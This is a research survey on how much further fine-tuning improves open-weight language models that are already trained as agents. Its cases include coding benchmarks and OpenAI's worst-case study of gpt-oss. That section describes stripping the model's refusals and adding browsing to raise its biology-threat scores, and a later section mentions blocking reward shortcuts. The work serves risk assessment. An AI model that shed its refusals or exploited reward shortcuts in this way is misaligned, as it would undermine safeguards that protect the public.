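As in the outside recipes, the model learns most from tasks it solves some of the time. Moonshot therefore measures how often the model solves each mathematics and logic problem after supervised fine-tuning and keeps those of moderate difficulty. Successful training gradually moves tasks out of this range. If an outsider later trains the finished model on a similar collection, it will have less to learn, because it already solves many of the tasks every time and may never solve many of the others.

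In newer systems, developers divide this training among specialist models. The *K2-Horizon* team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its largest model, one each for web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting uncertainty. Combining their weights into one model took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. The team then tested the combined model and used a final round of supervised fine-tuning to address remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar scaffold formats. As a result, outsiders who fine-tune the model have fewer of these spurious failures to fix.

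The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a similar approach. Kuaishou trains separate specialists for software repair, web development, command-line work, web search and general tasks, each with its own supervised and reinforcement learning stages. It then merges them through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model makes its own attempts and learns to match what the specialists would have done at each point. Kuaishou runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and trains across different scaffolds.

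An outsider who fine-tunes a model for one kind of task is doing roughly what one of these specialists has already gone through. The potential gain should be larger for work that no specialist covered. It should also be larger for skills that need an unusual training set-up, and developers keep adding those themselves. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, Moonshot trains a model to split a task among several copies that work in parallel. The reward is

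$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the model for creating helpers, because otherwise it tends to work alone. The model could earn that reward by starting many pointless helpers, so the middle term rewards helpers that finish their assignments. The last term measures whether the whole task succeeded. Moonshot lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that only the result counts in the end. On searches that require collecting many items, the system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. This comparison changes the scaffold as well as the training, so it does not isolate the effect of training. It does suggest that a model already trained as an agent can still improve when it is trained to work differently.

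The scale of this training has also grown quickly. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks up to a million tokens long, with sandboxes that keep their state between training rounds. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation and trained nine teacher models, which it then distilled into one model. The sandbox count is not comparable with the 45,320 tasks that Fu and colleagues built, because each sandbox is a virtual machine and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task. Outside projects still clearly work on a much smaller scale, but they can use some of the same equipment, since *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* notes that Moonshot has published its sandbox software.

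None of these counts shows what share of a model's total computing power went into agent training. *K2-Horizon* comes closest by listing how long each stage took. For its largest model, reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the final supervised training, which covered 330 billion tokens, took 8.6 days. These figures measure elapsed time, and the specialists trained in parallel, so they don't convert directly into shares of computing power. But they show that supervised training still takes up a large part of the schedule, even for a developer with its own reinforcement learning system.

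### What the developers of closed models disclose

Developers of closed models usually publish benchmark scores and some advice on prompts and tools, but few details about their training data or environments. The advice is indirect evidence of how they trained their models. For example, OpenAI publishes a description of `apply_patch`, a command for editing files in a particular format. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) report that GPT models prefer this command and that performance depends on respecting such preferences. They also found that xAI's Grok 4.20 did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, and better with separate tools for the same tasks. The researchers regard these habits as by-products of training.

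Such habits make any residual gain harder to measure. If an evaluator gives a GPT model an unfamiliar editing tool, the model's score before fine-tuning may understate its ability. Fine-tuning with that tool would then raise the score simply by teaching the model to use it, and the evaluator could have obtained much of that gain by supplying the tool the model already knew.

Gupta and colleagues built a scaffold that adapts to these preferences and gives the model clear feedback after each action. Models using it matched or exceeded their developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases across four coding benchmarks. Some of the improvements were large. On Deep-SWE, a set of 113 demanding software tasks, Kimi K3 solved 77.0%, compared with Moonshot's published 67.5%, and GPT-6 Sol solved 76.1%, compared with OpenAI's published 68.8%. Other differences in settings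 may account for part of this. Still, changing the scaffold can apparently add seven to ten points even after extensive in-house training, about as much as METR's scaffolding added to GPT-4. An evaluator who tries only fine-tuning would miss this gain.

### Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 at release

The Qwen models, which outsiders fine-tuned most, give the clearest sign that developers' own agent training now provides much of the gain that outside fine-tuning used to. Qwen reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 72.4% for Qwen3.5-27B and 77.2% for Qwen3.6-27B. The best outside fine-tunes of the older 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models had reached about 62%. The newer models score ten to fifteen points higher without further training, even though they are slightly smaller.

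Independent testing produced similar scores. Gupta and colleagues ran each model five times on all 500 tasks and got 74.4% for Qwen3.5-27B and 76.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Both scores are still far above those of the older fine-tunes. The gap between the two versions falls from 4.8 points to 1.9 when both use the same scaffold, so the newer version may be only slightly better at this test.

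The recipe that had worked best, in which Ludwig and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher, is also less promising for the two newer models. Both already scored higher than that teacher at release, so repeating the recipe would train them to imitate a weaker model. Anyone fine-tuning them would need a better teacher or reinforcement learning to expect a gain. Better teachers exist, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though Anthropic may not permit using it this way. Gupta and colleagues list a published score of 96.0% for that model.

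Qwen's agent training may have taken up the gain that outsiders used to get, but other changes to the models may also have contributed. The timing fits, and Qwen has described large-scale agent training for a related model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. But the newer models also had different pretraining from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and, unlike it, can reason at length before they act, which may help with bug repair regardless of agent training. Developers often change these things together. Moonshot, for instance, trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images before its new agent training, so a comparison with Kimi K2 cannot separate the two effects.

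In-house training also doesn't guarantee a high score. Qwen's earlier Qwen3-Coder 30B, which the company intended for agent work, has a published score of 51.6%, about ten points below the best outside fine-tunes of the Qwen2.5 models. The comparison is uneven because Qwen3-Coder 30B uses only a small part of its network for each token, but it shows that the quality of the developer's work and of the underlying model matters as much as whether the model had agent training.

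To isolate the effect, someone would have to apply the same outside recipe to one model before and after its developer's agent training. METR and Tencent both kept the pretraining fixed, but METR did not fine-tune the acting model, and Tencent tested one of its own training stages rather than what an outsider could add afterwards. The *K2-Horizon* team has now released checkpoints, saved copies of the weights, from every stage of training for all six of its models. An outsider could take one model's checkpoints from just before mid-training and from the end of training, and fine-tune both on the same few thousand trajectories. If in-house agent training took up the gain, the early checkpoint should improve a great deal but still end up well behind the finished model, which should improve only a little. If better pretraining is the main reason for today's high scores, the early checkpoint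 should come close to the finished model after this small amount of tuning.

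## OpenAI's further training of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), which reports the most direct test of how much further training adds to a model already trained as an agent. OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it, so it trained the model further in separate runs for cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. Biology scores rose a lot, but mostly because the model stopped refusing and used a web browser.

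### The model and the assumed attacker

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two models with about 117 and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, one of its strongest models at the time. The models learned to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that developers define. As released, the larger model solves 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, about as much as the best third-party fine-tunes of the older Qwen2.5 models. The smaller one solves 60.7%.

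A developer can't cut off access to a model after publishing its weights, as it can when the model runs only on its own servers. Safety reports on earlier open models mostly measured how often the released version refused harmful requests, which doesn't show what someone could do with it after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in a chosen field, and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To estimate the worst case, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few real attackers would have.

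OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The assumed budget of several million dollars is therefore large for a model of this size, and an attacker with that much money would be more likely to run short of good training data than of computing power.

Wallace and colleagues expected improvement in the specific areas they trained, but no "dramatic shifts in general capabilities", because the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. They mainly compared it with o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

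### Practice on hacking competitions

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the participant finds and exploits a weakness in a program or system to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI sorts these challenges into high-school, college and professional levels. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from the high-school and college levels and an unsorted group. The model worked in a command line with common security tools and could also use a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. The researchers used Cybench, a separate public collection, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final test.

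The trained model did slightly better on the professional challenges than the original, but the difference was within the confidence interval, so the gain could be a few points or zero. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained model scored three points below o3. These scores are pass@12, estimated from 16 attempts at each challenge, so they measure what the model can do with repeated tries more than how reliable it is.

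The researchers also used five cyber ranges, four rated easy and one medium, which are simulated networks where an agent must combine several steps to reach a goal. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. This is meaningful evidence of the models' absolute ability in 2025 but little evidence of the effect of training, because a model could improve considerably and still fail every range. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether any attempts succeeded with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some did, while the model card reports that no model solved any scenario.

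### The failures that remained

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain in cybersecurity. The original model never refused on these tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results. The browser didn't help much either. Even after training with it, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful in only 4% of cases.

Most of the failures OpenAI's researchers saw had little to do with cybersecurity. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, formatted tool calls incorrectly, ignored useful hints, and gave up on promising approaches or guessed at the answer. The researchers were not surprised that training on cybersecurity tasks added little, since gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general agent skills.

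This explains why more practice with security problems didn't help much, but not why the general failures persisted. Several of them, such as formatting errors and premature guesses, look like what METR calls spurious failures, which modest effort should fix. Yet the model had just practised with the same tools, under rewards that should have discouraged such mistakes. Perhaps these mistakes are harder to fix than they look, in which case there was little room left to improve at this budget. Or perhaps 264 challenges were too few, and a larger, more varied set would have helped more.

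An outside test suggests that refusals could have affected OpenAI's cybersecurity results. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 Cybench challenges at least once in ten attempts. In several responses it gave general advice about solving a challenge without taking the steps itself, which the testers call "soft refusals". OpenAI may not have counted such responses as refusals, or its prompts may have avoided them. But soft refusals probably did not hide a large gain in OpenAI's own experiment, because its researchers also tested a version trained not to refuse and saw no meaningful benefit in cybersecurity.

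### Imitation, choosing between actions and retrying

Besides reinforcement learning, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories from an internal precursor to o3. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded each message in its own style so that it would not have to imitate an unfamiliar one. Neither version improved the score.

Similar recipes had added more than forty points to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score for software repair. gpt-oss probably gained less in part because it had much less to learn from its teacher. Even o3 scored only a few points above gpt-oss on the professional challenges, whereas the Qwen model had started far behind its teachers.

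In another experiment, the model proposed several tool calls at each step and chose the best one itself. METR had done something similar with GPT-4, but used a separately trained model to choose. Wallace and colleagues found only a small improvement from having the model choose for itself. They report that none of these additional methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

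An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far that would go, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

to the scores they had. Here $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that resemble each other. If $\alpha$ is 1, every attempt is independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and each extra attempt adds less. Suppose $p$ is 10%. With independent attempts, the model would reach 75% after 14 tries, but with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 it would need 174.

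gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. This figure is rough. If it rests on the 16 attempts per challenge described in the model card, the curve extends to more than twenty times as many attempts as were measured. The formula also assumes that enough attempts will solve every challenge, though the model may be unable to solve some of them.

Hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for weaknesses on its own computers, but much less so against a live system, where failed attempts could alert the defenders. Retrying raises the score without changing the model, so the increase does not count as a residual gain. But reinforcement learning can build on occasional successes, so the rise with more attempts suggests that training had not brought out all of the model's latent capability.

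### Why biology scores rose

Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser while answering biology questions, and they also removed its refusals. Scores rose substantially on many tests, most clearly on a set of long questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

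That jump shows how misleading a default score can be, but it doesn't show that the model learned much biology or became a better agent. Because a refusal counts as a failure without reflecting a lack of ability, it is fairer to measure any further gain from the score of a version that does not refuse.

Results were less impressive on tests where refusals weren't the main obstacle. In one test, models must identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. The trained model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers had created training examples specifically for this weakness. On a newer test based on 52 unpublished procedures, every model scored below 36.4%, the threshold for the top fifth of experts. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, the only test for which the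 researchers report this method.

| Source of gain | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Ending refusals | Large on questions the released model refused | No meaningful gain |
| Web browsing | One of the two main sources | Useful in 4% of cases |
| Practice in the field | Some improvement, still below experts at finding errors in procedures | Slight, within the confidence interval |
| General skill as an agent | No separate measurement | Many basic failures remained |

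Browsing is harder to classify than refusals. Part of the benefit comes from giving a model access to information, which is a change to the scaffold. But OpenAI also gave the model agent training, using the browsing tasks it had used for Deep Research, its web research product. Wallace and colleagues name the browsing tool as a main source of improvement but don't say how much came from access and how much from training. If training contributed a large part, gpt-oss still had room to improve as an agent, at least in web search.

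SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, also tested the trained model. On average it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with browsing. OpenAI had not trained the competing open models in the same way, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI concluded that neither trained version reached its High level.

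### Limits of the experiment and METR's review

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their training sets were small and covered some skills much better than others. The cybersecurity set, for instance, had plenty of cryptography but no examples of previously unknown weaknesses in real software. The scaffolds were basic, and earlier studies had got better results by dividing work between several agents. Some abilities may also depend on knowledge that a model must acquire in pretraining. Several confidence intervals were a few points wide, especially in cybersecurity, so the tests could easily miss a small gain.

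The 2026 ICLR version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes fairly cautiously that the additional harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. This conclusion compares gpt-oss with models already available, and it could hold even if further training can generally produce large gains.

OpenAI was assessing its own product shortly before release, so outside scrutiny mattered. METR reviewed the method, but under tight constraints. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR saw an early draft with preliminary results from another model, o4-mini. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to the confidential draft, but it says this did not change its conclusions.

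METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it adopted nine. METR counts eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI followed five of the seven suggestions on elicitation, but only two of the six on additional tests. The changes included training data closer to the laboratory test and better reporting of refusals.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the trained model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close it came to the level that would have changed OpenAI's assessment.

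SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed the method. Together with METR, they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to let the model choose the best of several answers or actions in every test. OpenAI had already tried this in some tests and expected little further gain from the rest. That is reasonable with a release date approaching, but it means a known way of raising scores was only partly explored.

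METR also points out that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker exclude some plausible cases. A biology company with a larger budget than the assumed attacker might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which others could then misuse. With that budget, the company might improve the model more than OpenAI did in its study.

### What later fine-tunes of gpt-oss gained

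Two later projects found large gains in search from fine-tuning the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which had the same kind of in-house training. This suggests that earlier agent training isn't enough to explain the small gain in cybersecurity, since it should have limited the gains in search too.

Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce describe the first in *SFR-DeepResearch*. They gave the model a search engine, a page reader and Python, and used reinforcement learning on artificial questions that required long searches. They divided each attempt's advantage (its score relative to other attempts at the same question) by its number of steps. Without this division, long attempts dominated the training, and an 8-billion-parameter model they trained the same way began to repeat identical tool calls.

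On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the trained gpt-oss-20b scored 28.7%. OpenAI had reported 17.3% for the original model with tools, and 26.6% for Deep Research with o3. The trained and original models were tested in different scaffolds, so the 11.4-point rise is not due to training alone. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain to both their training and their improved workflow, which includes tools for managing memory and recovering from errors.

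They separated these two effects for their other starting models, Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B. FRAMES, the other test in this comparison, has questions that require facts from several sources.

| Starting model and test | Usual workflow | New workflow, untrained | New workflow, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 52.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B, FRAMES | 58.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
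| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.3% | 13.9% | 16.2% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, training produced roughly 60 to 75% of the total gain for these two models. If the share were the same for gpt-oss-20b, training would have added about seven to nine points. This estimate is rough, because the largest change to the workflow applied only to the Qwen models. gpt-oss handled long exchanges with tools better from the start, so Nguyen and colleagues kept its normal format.

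Chroma (2026), which makes search databases, provides a cleaner comparison. It trained gpt-oss-20b to find documents for another model to use, and tested the original and trained versions under the same conditions. It first fine-tuned the model on trajectories from larger models such as Kimi K2.5, then used reinforcement learning. Each round had 1,024 attempts, and progress levelled off after about 230 rounds, or about 235,000 attempts. The full project used more than 8,000 artificial tasks, about thirty times as many as OpenAI's cybersecurity run.

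After training, the model returned a document containing the answer in 79.8% of cases, up from 54.1%. Its score rose from 0.66 to 0.87 on BrowseComp-Plus, a public test of difficult searches, and from 0.75 to 0.92 on email searches, which were not among the reinforcement learning tasks. The untrained gpt-oss-120b scored 0.84 and 0.89 on the same two tests, so training raised the small model's scores slightly more than a nearly sixfold increase in size did.

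Some of this gain comes from learning an unusual scaffold, in which the model can keep only a limited amount of text in view and must delete documents it no longer needs. Chroma found that the share of relevant documents the model came across during its search rose from 64% to 74%, while the share it included in its final answer rose from 36% to 64%. Before training, the model had often found the right documents but left them out of its answer. Better instructions might have fixed some of that without training. The rest of the gain looks like a real improvement in search, since the trained model also found more of the relevant documents in fewer turns.

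These projects show that earlier agent training does not by itself make further gains small. They used a smaller model and trained it for search, where OpenAI had also seen improvement, so they do not overturn the cybersecurity result. But they make it more plausible that the small size of OpenAI's cybersecurity training set partly explains that result. There is also evidence that open models can still improve at security work. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) reports that further training raised three open-weight models' scores by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a test based on software vulnerabilities, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag challenges.

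### No test for self-improvement

OpenAI tracks a third risk, that a model might speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. Wallace and colleagues did no special training for this because they judged that gpt-oss was far from the High level and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the relevant agent skills much. The model had already practised many software and research tasks during its main training, so they thought it "likely already has a small elicitation gap".

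OpenAI tested the released model and the version without refusals on this kind of work. On one test, which asks a model to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff, the gpt-oss models scored two points below o4-mini. Such results measure current ability but can't show how much further training would improve it.

The judgement may well be right for software repair, where gpt-oss already scored about as high as the best fine-tunes of older models. But the search results complicate the reasoning behind it. At least part of the judgement was also fairly easy to test, because outside groups had already published suitable training material. SWE-smith alone offered about 50,000 software tasks with automatic checks, compared with the 264 challenges in OpenAI's cybersecurity training.

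## Small-budget tuning of other agent-trained open models

Research groups with modest budgets have also fine-tuned several other open models that their developers had already trained as agents. This added about two to nine points on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks resemble the ones developers train on. Gains were often larger on less familiar work or in an unfamiliar scaffold, though some of those results are based on very few tasks. The clearest exception is *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a gain of more than 20 points on one set of software tasks after a change in how the model collects its practice attempts.

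### 78 examples for GLM-4.5

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used only 78 trajectories to fine-tune GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had already trained for agent work. To produce these trajectories, four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 requests, continuing each until it succeeded. Sixty of the requests came from professional developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. The trajectories total about 3.3 million tokens, compared with Tencent's 200 billion.

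On AgencyBench, the model's average score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, rose from 17.0% to 34.3%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen examples, rather than large amounts of data, make a model a good agent.

AgencyBench is a weak test of that conclusion. It comes from the same group and has only ten tasks, such as building a chat program or comparing language models on a data set. These fall into the same two areas as the training examples, software development and research. The overlap may be even closer, because the paper's example of a user request nearly matches one of the ten test tasks. Both ask for a web version of the board game Gomoku, built in stages from a basic board to an advanced computer opponent. The researchers may have taken their example from the benchmark rather than the training data, but either way the two sets contain very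 similar work.

The researchers also report a wider average, which includes AgencyBench and rose from 43.0% to 57.2%. The untuned model's 43.0% matches an average of ten columns that counts each of AgencyBench's three measures once, but the same calculation gives the tuned model 54.0%. AgencyBench accounts for almost four fifths of the increase from 43.0% to 54.0%, and the other scores changed much less. The first two columns of numbers below come from tests in SII CLI, the scaffold from the researchers' own institute that they also used to collect the training data. The last two come from tests without it.

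| Test | In SII CLI, untuned | In SII CLI, tuned | Without it, untuned | Without it, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline customer service | 28.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 36.8 | 45.6 | 52.6 | 49.1 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 33.6 | 36.6 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| EvalPlus HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| EvalPlus MBPP (short programs) | 79.6 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
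| SciCode, main problems | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| SciCode, sub-problems | 25.3 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 28.1 |
| Average of these seven | 42.1 | 45.6 | 48.7 | 49.7 |

Within the SII CLI scaffold, tuning raised GLM-4.5's score by 3.4 points on average, mostly in customer service. But the scaffold had lowered the untuned model's score by about 6.5 points, and tuning recovered only roughly half of that loss, so the tuned model with the scaffold still scored below the untuned model without it. Without the scaffold, tuning added only about one point and lowered the retail score.

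The researchers could not repeat this check on AgencyBench because its tasks need tools. Some of the 28-point gain presumably also comes from adapting to SII CLI. Some may be real improvement at long development projects, but ten tasks are too few to tell how much.

Xiao and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5 on three public data sets for comparison. With 10,000 coding examples, the score on AgencyBench, their main test, rose by 2.7 points. It fell by 8.4 points with 7,610 web research examples and by 15.9 with 260 trajectories published by Z.ai. The web examples also lowered the average of the other seven scores by almost ten points. Fine-tuning a model that is already a competent agent can easily make it worse, as it did on AgencyBench with two of the four data sets.

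### Bug repair with Qwen3-Coder-30B

Qwen3-Coder-30B is a natural candidate for further training because it is fairly small and its 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified leaves room for improvement. Han and colleagues list a version of it at 62.0% and credit reinforcement learning in mini-SWE-agent, but that entry is a mistake. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reached the 62.0% without training the model, by running it 32 times on each task in the OpenHands scaffold and having a separate reward model pick the attempt most likely to be correct.

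The ten points therefore come from selecting among the model's attempts and are not a residual gain. The model often produces a correct repair in one attempt and a wrong one in the next, so a good judge can raise the score by picking the correct one. Qwen3-Coder-Max, a stronger model from the same family, rose from 67.0% to 74.6% in the same way.

Shum and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model, after a warm-up stage. It reached 51.8% when the reward came from test results alone and 54.8% when the reward model's scores also counted. They also tried a reward model that was about as good at picking the best attempt but scored the rest unreliably. The model trained with it solved 15.0% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, compared with 32.5% for the best version. Two outsiders with the same model and budget could therefore reach opposite conclusions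 about how much it can still learn, depending on the reward model they used.

*SWE-MeM* (2026) directly measures the gain from training Qwen3-Coder-30B to work with only 32,000 tokens of text in view. This limit lowered the model's score to 38.6%. A new workflow for managing the agent's memory raised it to 58.4% without training. Supervised fine-tuning then raised it to 58.8%, and reinforcement learning to 60.2%. Training contributed 1.8 of the 21.6 points gained, or about nine bug reports out of 500.

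Qwen3-Coder-30B could learn little from the supervised stage because it had produced the repair attempts itself, and GPT-5.1 had contributed only the parts about memory. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general model, the same trajectories came from a much better agent, and its score rose from 5.2% to 43.4%. That increase includes the effect of the workflow, but the smaller model clearly had far more to learn from the examples because it started from such a low score.

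The 1.8-point gain probably understates how much training could improve Qwen3-Coder-30B. Han and colleagues started from the general Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is the same size, and reached 63.5% in mini-SWE-agent. They used Claude and a strong open model as teachers, the hidden tests to help select the best action at each step, and a reward that also depended on how the agent had worked. The scaffolds differ, but the result is about twelve points above Qwen3-Coder-30B's published score, so Qwen's agent training had apparently not brought a model of this size close to its limit.

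### Finding the faulty code

*NINJA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to find the files and functions that need to change, which is one part of bug repair. In its scaffold, one copy of the model searches the project and sends other copies to inspect promising files. Each of these other copies starts with an empty history, so the record of the whole search does not take up the space it needs for code.

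The researchers first trained the model on successful trajectories from Claude Haiku 4.5. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how well the model's list of locations matched the ones the maintainers had edited and on whether its tool calls worked. They repeated the training in OrcaLoca, an older single-agent scaffold. The scores below measure accuracy within the first five guesses on 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects absent from the training data.

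| Scaffold | Training | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrcaLoca | None | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| OrcaLoca | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 45.5% |
| NINJA | None | 79.3% | 71.1% |
| NINJA | Supervised only | 82.3% | 71.8% |
| NINJA | Reinforcement learning only | 84.8% | 69.5% |
| NINJA | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 77.3% |

In the new scaffold, training added 11.3 points for files and 6.2 for functions. Changing the scaffold without training added 15.3 points for files and 32.1 for functions. Imitation alone helped little here too, and reinforcement learning alone made the model slightly worse at finding functions. Fang and colleagues explain that the untrained model sometimes broke the required format or made tool calls that failed. They say the supervised stage gave reinforcement learning a steadier start.

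The trained model also did better than its teacher, which scored 84.0% and 76.3% in the same scaffold, so it had not simply copied Claude's habits. The reward is one likely reason the gain was larger than in *SWE-MeM*. A list of locations can be partly right, whereas a full repair either passes its tests or fails, so the model can learn from imperfect attempts that are better than its others. The training also seems to have done little harm to other abilities, since scores on general reasoning tests stayed about the same.

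### Reinforcement learning on newer Qwen models

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to repair bugs while working inside three existing scaffolds, without changing how the scaffolds work. The training blocked shortcuts, such as looking up the real fix in the project's history. On SWE-bench Verified, the model's score rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode.

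These are substantial gains for a task Qwen had already trained for. The model improved most in the scaffold where it had done worst, and the gap between its best and worst scaffold shrank from 6.8 to 3.8 points, so it probably learned in part how to work in each scaffold. The rest of the gain looks like better bug repair, since all three trained scores are above the best untrained one.

A badly chosen scaffold can inflate the reported gain from fine-tuning. Han and colleagues list gpt-oss-120b at 26.0% in mini-SWE-agent, but OpenAI reported 62.4% at release with its own set-up. A researcher who started from the lower score could report a 36-point gain without exceeding OpenAI's published result.

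In standard reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, which happens often when one mistake can ruin hours of work. In *SPROUT*, Liu and colleagues address this with a system that saves the files and the conversation after every turn. When attempts fail, the model reads the test results, chooses an earlier turn, and continues from there with a different next step. Each task gets eight attempts: two from the beginning and three branches from each of those. The researchers remove the model's review of the failures from the text before training, so the model has to learn to make the better choice without it.

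They trained Qwen3.8-27B on real software tasks with this method and, for comparison, with the standard one.

| Test | Untuned | Standard method | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| Deep-SWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| Average | 49.8% | 49.1% | 63.0% |

The standard method improved the model on SWE-bench Pro, the test most like the training tasks, but made it worse on the other two, for no net gain. A better way of collecting attempts on the same tasks raised the average score by 13 points, so an outsider who tried only the standard method could easily have wrongly concluded that Qwen3.8-27B had little room left to improve. The new method also took about 40% less time per training step.

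The Deep-SWE gain is only four of 113 tasks and could be chance. The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage, since researchers have less reason to get the best results from the method they hope to replace. Even so, the 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench is large enough to take seriously, especially as those tasks cover much more than repairing software projects.

The same search also works without training. Kimi K3 solved 98.2% of Deep-SWE when it could go back and retry with feedback from the tests, compared with 72.3% in a single attempt. The higher score shows how many tasks the model can solve when given feedback on what went wrong, but it is not a fair test score because an agent at work would not have that feedback.

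### New languages and new interfaces

Two other studies trained Qwen models on tasks that the developer's own training probably covered less. In *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-27B to translate C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. They first trained it on a lot of Rust code, then on millions of examples of Rust programs with formal proofs, many of them about fixing errors, and finally on matching C and Rust programs.

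The share of 200 C programs that the model correctly translated into Rust within six attempts rose from 72.3% to about 87.3%, averaged over five runs. It then scored higher than the much larger GLM-5 and about three points below Claude Code. The test limits each reply to 1,536 tokens, which may favour a model that has learned to write the translation directly. Most of the gain is probably real, but much of it came from teaching the model more about Rust rather than drawing out abilities it already had.

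The same training lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 72.4% to about 70.5%. Zhao and colleagues suspect mild forgetting, a common effect of training a whole network on one narrow subject. But the drop is only about nine tasks out of 500, close to the margin of error in Gupta and colleagues' test of the untuned model, so chance could explain much of it. Even if the whole drop is real, the model lost about two points on general bug repair while gaining fifteen on translation.

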